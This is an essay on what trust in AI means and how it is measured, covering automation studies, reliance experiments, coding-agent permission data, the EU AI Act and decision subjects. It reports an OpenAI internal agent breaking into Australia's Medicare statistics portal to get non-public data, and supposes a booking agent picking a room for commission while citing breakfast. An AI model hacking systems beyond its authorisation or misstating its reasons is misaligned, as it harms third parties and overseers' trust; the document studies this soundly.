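As stated, this test is too easy to pass. The officer might notice if half the scores became absurd, but not if the error rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent. Her trust would count as warranted because it would respond to *some* change in the model, but it would not protect her from a more gradual decline. Jacovi and colleagues partly deal with this in discussing measurement, where they treat the size of the response as the level of warranted trust.

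They distinguish two causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor in this way because the doctor cites respected studies. The loan officer might be reassured to learn that the model considers income and past repayments, and alarmed to learn that it counts the commas in the application. A user with no idea what good reasoning would look like cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is.

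Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as a patient may trust a doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can come from experts, from the model's record in use, or from tests on cases with known answers. The user then depends on the evaluation as well as the model, so the test cases must resemble the ones she will face. Good results for salaried applicants give the officer little reason to trust the model's scores for self-employed ones.

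Both causes can fail when the agent books the wedding hotel. The agent may say it chose the £540 room for the breakfast, which sounds sensible, but if it chose the room for the commission, the woman hasn't understood its reasoning. It may also have an excellent record if the company counts every booking with the right dates and a price under the limit as correct.

Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in developers outside their definitions, and treat it as trust between people. But they say the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, and they want developers to state which contracts their systems keep, so that users don't assume others. If the company promised the woman the best-value room, it broke that promise when the agent favoured the hotel that paid. If it promised only a room on the right dates for less than £600, the agent kept the contract, and she trusted it to do something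 nobody had promised. In that case, whether the company let her down depends on what else it led her to expect.

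## When do people in fact accept risk from automated systems?

A user who gives an AI agent her bank card takes a risk, whether or not philosophers would call her attitude trust. Psychologists and engineers have studied such choices since the 1980s, beginning with automated systems that controlled pumps. Many of the experiments only ask people how much they trust a system. The answers may be evidence of willingness to accept risk, but people take no risk by answering. In other experiments, people act on a system's output, but they often lose little or nothing if it is wrong.

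### Early research on automation

In the late 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that theories of trust between people could also explain how operators treat machines. She and Neville Moray tested the idea with a simulated pasteurisation plant (*Trust in Automation, Part II*, 1996). Participants could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand, and they rated their trust in it. They used automation they trusted and watched it less closely, and took manual control when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate equipment.

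John Lee and Moray used a similar plant in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992). When a pump developed a fault, operators' trust fell and then recovered gradually, but trust alone did not explain when they took over. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators generally chose automatic control when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted it less. An operator who has little trust in the automatic pump may therefore still use it if she expects to do worse by hand. Comparing these two ratings makes more sense than comparing trust with perceived risk, as the 1995 model does, because both ratings are about how well the same job will get done.

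An operator who relied on a faulty pump lost only simulated output, but people outside the laboratory have lost much more. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help, often because it has given too many false alarms. In a 1995 case of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket because its satellite antenna had come loose and its officers failed to notice, for more than a day, that the automatic navigation was taking them off course. In a 1987 case of disuse, someone had muffled the warning whistle in a freight train's cab with tape. The train ran past a stop signal in Maryland into the path of a passenger train, and sixteen people died.

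In *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004), Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. This is closer to the expectation in the 1995 definition than to the willingness. Lee and See treated willingness as an intention that trust may produce, and reliance as behaviour that may follow. In their account, trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because reliance also depends on how busy the operator is, how much time she has and how confident she is that she can do the job herself.

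Lee and See also wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. A user trusts her assistant too much if it gets 80 per cent of dates right but she trusts it as though it got 99 per cent right. They added resolution, meaning that her trust changes noticeably when the system's abilities do, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions or occasions rather than to the system as a whole.

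Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and a user who knows this accepts nine answers in ten, chosen at random. In 81 per cent of cases she accepts a right answer, and in 1 per cent she rejects a wrong one, so she responds correctly 82 per cent of the time. Accepting every answer would raise that to 90 per cent, but to do better still, she needs some way to tell which answers are wrong.

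### Two experiments with failing machines

In several of the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast how well business students would do, and paid them more if the forecasts they used were accurate. Some participants first saw an algorithm's forecasts, some saw a person's, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether to rely on the algorithm or the person. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which adapts the design to test language models, describes this choice as a bet. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The stakes were small amounts of real money, and participants who avoided the better forecaster tended to earn less.

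In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided each of 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it guide them badly. Minutes later a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot when it offered to guide them out. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Nobody was in danger, but their behavior showed trust in the robot if they believed the fire was real.

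The forecasters had time to think, and the experimenters offered them the alternative, whereas the people in the smoke had to move at once and think of the other exit themselves. That may explain the different results, though the experiments also differed in nearly everything else. Both results are reasons not to predict what people will do from the number of errors they have seen.

### What people say about their trust

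Companies often try to win trust by telling people about their technology. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses published in advance, to test whether this works. They gave 280 Italian adults one of three texts to read: a history of AI, a description of its technical abilities, or, for comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI systems in health care, insurance and personal relationships, and rated each from 1 to 7.

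The texts made no significant difference to trust. They came closest to significantly affecting people's willingness to comply with the system, which averaged 4.51 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The system's purpose mattered more. Participants trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in relationships. They also preferred systems that recommend things to systems that generate them, although Guidi and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Everyone received £1.50 whatever they answered, and the systems were imaginary, so participants risked nothing by saying they trusted them. The texts were also largely about AI in general, and a user might pay more attention to a page about a specific product's errors.

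Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, also in a preregistered experiment. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer under a chatbot's answers. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each describing a risk, with an example of a bad answer and why it was bad. Some sets focused on health, and some also explained how language models come to make such mistakes. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

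The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the cards about health lowered it more than the general ones. But people who had seen the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions, averaging 3.85 against 3.97 for those who had seen only the disclaimer, a difference that was not significant. The warnings seem to have made people warier in general without making them feel surer about when to be wary. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could recognise a bad answer, so even a rise in confidence wouldn't have shown that people had become better at it.

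The cards lowered trust more for some uses than for others. AI became less favored relative to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but people still preferred it for companionship. Participants also agreed more readily that AI assistants were competent or honest than that they would act on the assistants' advice or tell them about their own health. So people who thought well of an assistant were not always equally willing to be vulnerable to it. Here too, participants received a fixed payment and had no decision to make about their health.

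In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant watched a classifier label 14 images. The classifier made no mistakes for some participants and raised one false alarm for the rest. The false alarm was either minor or serious and came first, last or at a random point.

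Average trust was 3.27 out of 5 in the groups assigned minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned serious ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". That reaction is reasonable, because users have reason to demand a more reliable system when they could lose a lot. The effect of timing is harder to defend, because an error on the last image is no more informative than the same error on the first unless the classifier is getting worse.

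The evidence that late, serious errors are especially damaging is modest. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant. They found significant differences between individual conditions only among the "military" participants, and concluded that people forgive less when the stakes are high. But a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the context had no significant effect overall. The stakes were also part of the role-play, and participants earned the same hourly rate whatever they thought of the classifier.

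People also change their opinion of a system when they have to correct it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants checked a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others redrew the boxes. Those who redrew them trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether or not they believed it was learning from their corrections. Everyone thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

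When Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program that picked out the words most relevant to a text's topic, corrections had no such effect, and everyone thought the program was getting better. In this version, participants were adjusting judgments rather than fixing clear mistakes. A consultant who corrects dates all day could therefore come to underrate her assistant. She will overrate it if she forgets her corrections.

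People who use an AI system more often tend to trust it more. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at an average of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than those who did not (3.06 compared with 3.35). Use may increase trust, but people who already trust a tool are also likely to use it more, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

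Bouyzourn and Birch found that the students rated ChatGPT poorly at providing references, which it often invented. Oddly, a student's rating of it on this task was still the best single predictor of their overall trust in it. One postgraduate said he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

### Following advice

Stated trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how far they agreed with the advice, so many people could still trust a system but ignore its advice, or follow the advice despite distrusting the system.

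*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* describes only eight students, all computer science graduate students, who relied on AI more than on the human experts they trusted. It relies on the students' own accounts of how they used AI. One knew AI made mistakes but could check it without anyone judging, "so I use it way more than I probably should". The students avoided teaching assistants because they were afraid of looking incompetent. In their studies, they seem to be choosing between the risk that a chatbot gives them a wrong answer and the risk that a teaching assistant thinks less of them. A student can consider a teacher's answers excellent and still be unwilling to be vulnerable to the teacher's opinion.

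*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which the researchers could observe people taking advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to argue for, and could change their answer after each conversation. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

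| | Chatbot with a record of right answers | Chatbot with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | persuaded them 67% of the time | persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | persuaded them 38% of the time | persuaded them 48% of the time |

People learned whom to listen to only when they received feedback. Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots in the bottom row as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, and relied on it less only after they saw it was wrong. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, chatbots persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

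People still turn away from a machine that fails, as Dietvorst's participants did, but only if they find out about the failure. A consultant may learn of a wrong date because the client complains, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks harmless may not discover a wrong answer for years.

A good record can also leave people open to being misled. In the first experiment, some participants used a chatbot that answered four out of four questions correctly and then argued for a wrong answer. On average, it moved their confidence about 46 points towards that answer. They had good reason to listen to it, since they had checked its earlier answers. But the researchers had changed its goal, much as someone might secretly put a worse model behind a familiar interface.

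Participants who followed bad advice risked only getting a quiz question wrong. The questions were also hard enough that another group of students got only 47 per cent of them right, when guessing would give 50. In the first two experiments, the final conversation was about a question on which the participant had been especially unsure. People in that position lose little by changing their answer, and might hold out longer on a subject they knew or if a mistake cost them money.

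### Letting AI act

A user who takes advice from an AI still decides whether to act on it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would also let an AI act for them. They showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult about new situations, let draft a message for them to review, or let act for them.

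Participants turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of the choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. The consulting and acting choices concerned the same six situations, including an apology and the screening of job candidates, so the difference between those two rates must come from what the adviser would be allowed to do. The drafting choices are harder to compare because they concerned other situations.

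When people were only choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked the AI adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. That preference disappeared when they chose advisers for particular jobs. People may enjoy an argument when they can ignore the recommendation, but have less use for one when the adviser is about to send the message. All these choices were hypothetical, so Park and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do.

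In Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. It found a payment deadline in a folder, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, checked which version of an assignment was ready to hand in, and wrote and sent an email to a professor. The students trusted it least with the email (3.10 out of 5), which was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5). They were often unhappy when it acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even if they thought it had done the job well.

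Pochampally and colleagues had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet it did not provoke the same reaction. They conclude that people withdraw trust when an agent's action is visible to others and irreversible. That is plausible, but only the email task involved such an action. In the assignment task the agent only had to check the files, not submit them, so the students may just have been distinguishing between an agent that reports to them and one that acts. They also had little at stake. The documents were invented and the email account was set up for the test, so no student could have been embarrassed in front of a real professor.

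### Coding agents at work

Software developers provide the best evidence about people with something to lose. Many now use coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the developer's own computer, where a bad command can delete files or reveal passwords. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use the company's agent, Claude Code, which at that time asked for permission before each action unless the user had told it not to. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions.

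The experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but this protects them less than approving every step would, because some mistakes will be finished before they notice them.

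Anthropic describes the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may just have got round to changing the settings. People who had a bad experience early on may also have given up, so that those who reach 750 sessions were more comfortable with the agent from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar limit in records of chatbot conversations, which contain what users say next but little about what they believe or later decide.

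Even users who approve each action may not be reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. To test whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

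The testers were not working on their own projects and the dangerous command never ran, so developers with their own files at risk might be more careful. Anthropic also published these figures to argue for a product, an automatic check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, one would expect a decline over a session if people were tired of being asked, and it is hard to explain as growing trust based on evidence.

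Developers' accounts suggest that this happens in real work too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. A developer may read every line of a program and still miss a command that copied her passwords while the agent was writing it, because the command's effects need not appear in the code.

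Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. They did not establish the cause, but the heaviest users may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to deal with. That seems more likely than bad news making people careless. They also found that the freedom people gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. OpenClaw's student users, by contrast, changed their minds from task to task. The two findings may be compatible because the developers' activities were all parts of making software and differed less than finding a file differs from writing to a professor.

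Some people let an agent act freely even though they know it may do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once"). According to the paper, such users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. We can't estimate from these reports how often automatic approval ends badly, because people seldom write a report when nothing goes wrong. But these are trusting actions by people with something real to lose, who may be motivated more by the nuisance of being asked than by a good opinion of the agent.

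When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give their agents more freedom, the developers wanted more than reliability. In more than half of the responses, they asked for agents that have firm limits, that people can observe, or whose actions people can undo. Each makes errors less harmful or easier to catch, so a developer who got them could let the agent do more without becoming more willing to accept risk.

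Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automatic check instead of permission requests, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Before then, users had to change a setting to let the agent act without asking. Now a user may never have thought about it, in which case her sessions are not evidence that she accepted any risk.

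## What about people who bear the risk without having agreed to it?

A developer whose coding agent deletes her files could have chosen a stricter setting, but a loan applicant can't change the settings of the AI system that scores his credit. The bank decides whether to use the score, a loan officer reads it, and the applicant either gets the loan or doesn't. Researchers use the term "decision subjects" for people who are affected by an AI-assisted decision but don't operate the system, such as this applicant or a patient whose hospital uses AI to read her scans. An AI system can also put people at risk even when no one uses it to make a decision about them, for instance by breaking into a database that holds their records.

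Under the 1995 definition, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, but these people are vulnerable whether or not they are willing. A patient who doesn't know that software read her scan isn't trusting the software, because she hasn't recognised any risk from it. An applicant who objects to the credit score but applies anyway because he needs a mortgage depends on the score without trusting it.

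People with no choice can still trust. A patient may know about the software that reads her scan and think well enough of it that she would have agreed to its use if the hospital had asked. She is willing to be vulnerable, although her willingness isn't what exposed her to the risk. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter and say that a loan applicant can trust the bank's model only if he has a choice about its use. On either view, turning up for a scan is no evidence that a patient trusts the software that reads it.

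### When there is no alternative

Some people have more choice than others about accepting the risk. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, suggest that a patient who finds a doctor's AI-based recommendation unfair may want to change doctors or clinics. She can't easily do that in a town with one hospital. A loan applicant can apply to another bank, but this won't help him if both banks buy their scores from the same company.

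An employee who refuses to use a system at work can lose their job. Suppose a warehouse starts allocating shifts with software, and every employee uses it from the first day because there is no other way to get a shift. Adoption would be 100 per cent even if all of them hated the software, so the manager would be wrong to report that figure as a sign of trust. She would learn more by keeping the old rota available and counting how many employees switched back, as long as the old rota offered equally good shifts.

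Public services often leave people even less choice. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, note that citizens often have to use a service, and pay for it through taxes or insurance premiums, whether or not they want AI involved. They argue that asking for citizens' informed consent, as some writers propose, is "de facto meaningless" if a welfare office or police force offers no alternative without AI.

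People who distrust a public service may avoid it if they can. Laux and colleagues describe an experiment in which American participants trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were less willing to bring a case before it, even though they thought it might be quicker and cheaper. The person bringing a case can decide to stay away, but the defendant has to face whichever judge the court provides.

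People who can't refuse an AI system may still be able to protest against it. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children. Families could not opt out of either, but public criticism helped to end such programmes. People who can't opt out also have a greater need for a right to challenge decisions and for someone independent to hear the challenge.

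### What builders and applicants mean by trust

Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people who build or manage AI decision aids and seven decision subjects. The builders each worked for a different company, in fields including law, finance and medicine. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. The researchers found them partly through friends and colleagues, and none had been judged by a tool made by the interviewed builders. Interviews with fourteen people can show what trust may mean to each group, but not how common each view is.

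Both groups said that trust requires a risk and an expectation that the AI will help people reach their goals. Four builders and one decision subject added that the task must be complex, by which some of them meant that the answer is too hard for the person to check. The risk need not be to money or health. The loan applicant recalled feeling vulnerable even to a dating app, when its recommendations seemed to imply that the applicant was ugly.

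Several builders distinguished trust from use. One observed that people may follow an AI's recommendations because they "have no other solutions". Another was willing to assume trust was intact as long as people kept using the product and didn't complain too much. That may be a reasonable rule for customers who can cancel a subscription, but it is useless for a rejected job applicant, who has nothing to cancel and may not know software was involved.

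For some decision subjects, trust in the AI also depended on the people using it. One job applicant thought employers should at least tell candidates about the system, so that nobody loses a chance because they don't know how it works. Another would have preferred a decision made entirely by a machine or entirely by a person, saying that when the two are mixed, nobody knows whose view takes priority.

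Both groups wanted more interaction with AI systems, but for different purposes. Builders wanted users to be able to question a system and explore its recommendations. Decision subjects wanted to negotiate the result, and described themselves as "statistics" or as people the AI had "filtered out". They were also less interested in explanations. One said that anyone with time to study an explanation would have made the decision themselves. Some builders thought being open about how they prepared their data would win trust, but no decision subject mentioned this.

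Part of the contrast may come from the interviews themselves. Vereschak and colleagues asked builders how they established trust in their AI, and asked decision subjects whether they had ever trusted AI too much or too little. The first question was likely to draw answers about product features, and the second to draw complaints. But the two groups' positions do differ, because only the builders can change the system.

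### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

If people can't refuse a risk, somebody else has to decide how much of it they should bear. The EU's AI Act sets rules for making that decision. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act confused whether an AI system is trustworthy with whether its risks are acceptable.

The draft banned uses of AI whose risks it classed as "unacceptable". It allowed high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job candidates, but any risks that remained after safety measures had to be "acceptable". They also needed a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they went on sale. The Commission wrote that this would ensure a high level of trustworthiness, so in effect a system became trustworthy once somebody had found its risks acceptable.

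Laux and colleagues mainly object that the draft usually left this judgment to the developer, who wants to sell the system. Developers of many high-risk systems could choose between checking their own work and hiring an outside auditor. The draft defined roles for the companies that provide, distribute and use AI, but not for the people AI makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues also object that a single verdict before a system goes on sale can't settle whether it is trustworthy, because that depends on continuing checks and on how institutions use the system.

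A risk can be acceptable overall but not to the people who bear it. Suppose a bank's staff wrongly refuse 40 out of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid their loans, with the errors spread evenly across occupations. A new AI model wrongly refuses only 20, but all of them are among the 100 self-employed applicants. An official who looks at the total may well approve the model because it halves the number of errors, even though it raises a self-employed applicant's chance of being wrongly refused from 4 to 20 per cent.

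One reply is that officials have to judge acceptable risk because individuals can't assess every system they encounter. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act as creating a division of labour in which companies certify their systems, regulators oversee the certification, and a mark on the product lets other people benefit from checks they couldn't do themselves. People rely on similar checks when they use lifts and medicines. Letting individuals refuse could also defeat a system's purpose, because people committing tax fraud, for example, would opt out of a system that checks for it.

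This is a good reason for experts to measure risks, but not for them to decide which risks are worth taking. An engineer can estimate how many mortgage applications a model will wrongly refuse, but her training doesn't help her decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in exchange for a faster service.

A public vote on acceptable risk could leave defendants worse off than a decision by officials. In another experiment that Laux and colleagues review, participants considered it worse for an algorithm to miss a future offender than to predict a crime that never happens. Many criminal justice systems have the opposite priority, which is to avoid convicting innocent people even if some guilty people go free. The participants were also judging a risk that falls mainly on defendants.

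Even if the division of labour is sensible, it depends on auditors doing their job properly. Laux and colleagues point out that under the draft, developers would choose and pay their own outside auditors, so an auditor who wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. They add that groups that have historically suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else.

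The final Act, adopted in 2024, still requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. It does more for decision subjects than the draft did, because organisations will have to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act aims to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. Not setting such a goal makes the Act easier to defend, because a regulator can limit a risk without claiming that anyone has agreed to bear it.

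Many of these protections have not started. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require anyone to assess an AI system before it turns down a loan applicant.

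### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

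Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal.

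OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public found out on 24 September.

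The damage seems to have been small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information. In its email, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But an agent looking for non-public medical data had got into a government server, and the people whose records Medicare holds had no say in whether it would find any.

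It is hard to identify anyone who accepted the risk on their behalf. OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards, but a company can accept risks only to itself, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Services Australia knew that any public website may attract hackers, but it didn't know about this agent and hadn't authorised it to enter. Customers who accept ChatGPT's terms don't agree to anything for other Australians, and this agent wasn't the product they use. No regulator had weighed the risk for everyone, as the EU's Act envisages. The Australian government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

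Medicare patients may have trusted Services Australia with their records, or merely depended on it because they needed the insurance. Neither trusting the agency nor depending on it gave OpenAI permission to do anything. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to "rebuild trust with the Australian people". Some Australians may have trusted ChatGPT with their homework or emails, but few can have had any view about an internal agent they had never heard of, so there was little trust in that agent to rebuild.

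They did have an interest in hearing about the breach sooner. Services Australia confirmed only on 15 September that the weakness the agent had used was real. Other hackers could presumably have used it for nearly three months after the break-in. An email in June would not have made anyone's exposure voluntary, but it could have let the agency start fixing the website then.

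## Why does a claim about trust in AI need a concrete user scenario?

OpenAI's promise to rebuild trust with the Australian people could mean several things. An accountant in Perth might become willing to upload her clients' tax returns to ChatGPT, or Medicare patients might stop worrying about their records. Either could happen without the other, and OpenAI would have to do different things to achieve each.

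Suppose the maker of an AI assistant adds links to sources under every answer and announces that the links will increase trust. If trust is a willingness to accept a risk from a particular party on a particular matter, the announcement is incomplete because it leaves out who will become more willing and what they will be willing to risk.

### Filling in the claim

A claim about how a feature affects trust in an AI assistant has to specify the user, because the same feature might affect two users differently. For example, a retired man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache, and the answer links to many medical articles. He can't judge the articles, but he is impressed that there are so many, so he might be more willing to act on the answer. A pharmacist who asked the same question could open the links and notice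 that two of them concern a different drug, which might make her less willing.

The scenario also has to specify what the user trusts the AI to do, because Mayer and colleagues insisted on the question "trust them to do what?". They asked whether someone who trusts a person with one task will also trust that person more with an unrelated task, without evidence about the second. Their model suggests that judgments of ability may not carry over. The man may have had a year of good crossword answers from the assistant, but he can't judge from them how well it handles drug interactions.

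The possible loss matters. Warfarin and ibuprofen together can cause serious bleeding, whereas a wrong answer about which supermarket sells the cheapest ibuprofen would cost the man about a pound. He could reasonably accept the assistant's word on the price and refuse it on the bleeding, even if he thought it equally accurate on both.

His alternatives depend on the time. He can phone his pharmacist on a Tuesday afternoon, but late on a Sunday night he may have to either rely on the assistant's answer or sleep badly. Mayer and colleagues say that what a given level of trust leads to depends on circumstances such as the alternatives, the stakes and the balance of power. If the company finds that more people act on its medical answers on Sundays, closed pharmacies may be a better explanation than the links.

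The links are also an awkward case because the pharmacist may use the assistant more now that she can check it, without becoming more willing to be vulnerable to it. Baltes and colleagues describe an argument by Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi that explanations of an AI's output cannot contribute directly to trust, because they are a form of monitoring. Baltes and colleagues also report that explanations often fail to increase trust and in many cases reduce it. A reduction can be good, since an explanation that reveals an error should make people trust the system less.

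The company might reply that it meant most users and most questions. That claim is legitimate, but it is an average that depends on which users and questions someone chooses to include. If the company tests the links on a thousand requests for recipes and one question about warfarin, the average will barely reflect the only answer that could put someone in hospital.

### Questions with nothing at stake

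Researchers often test claims about trust in AI by showing people a system and asking how much they trust it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that when the task is trivial, this measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. A user who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the AI, and nothing bad happens to her if it is wrong. Her opinion also doesn't show whether the AI is trustworthy, because nobody has tested what it can do.

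They illustrate the problem with ERASER, a collection of language tasks that researchers use to study whether people can interpret a model's decisions. They sorted seven of its datasets by how much effort the task would take a person and whether a mistake would have a bad consequence. They estimated effort from text length, with the boundary at about 774 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes a few minutes to read. Only two or three datasets had both long texts and bad consequences for mistakes. In one of them, the reader has to work out from a scientific article whether a treatment significantly raised or lowered some outcome in a clinical trial. The articles average 4,761 tokens, and a doctor who relied on a model's answer instead of reading the article could give patients a useless treatment.

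The length of a question is a crude measure of how much the user depends on the AI. The man's question about ibuprofen is one line long, but he cannot answer it himself. Jacovi and colleagues allow for such cases, adding that even easy tasks may require trust if the stakes are high.

Their claim that trust requires the user to take on a risk is stricter than the 1995 definition, under which a person can be willing to take a risk without taking one. An interviewer could ask the man, on a day when he has no headache, whether he would take ibuprofen on the assistant's word alone. He risks nothing by answering, but the question is still about his willingness to accept a real risk. The question would be a poor one only if he had no such risk to think about. But someone who wants to observe a trusting action has to give people something to lose.

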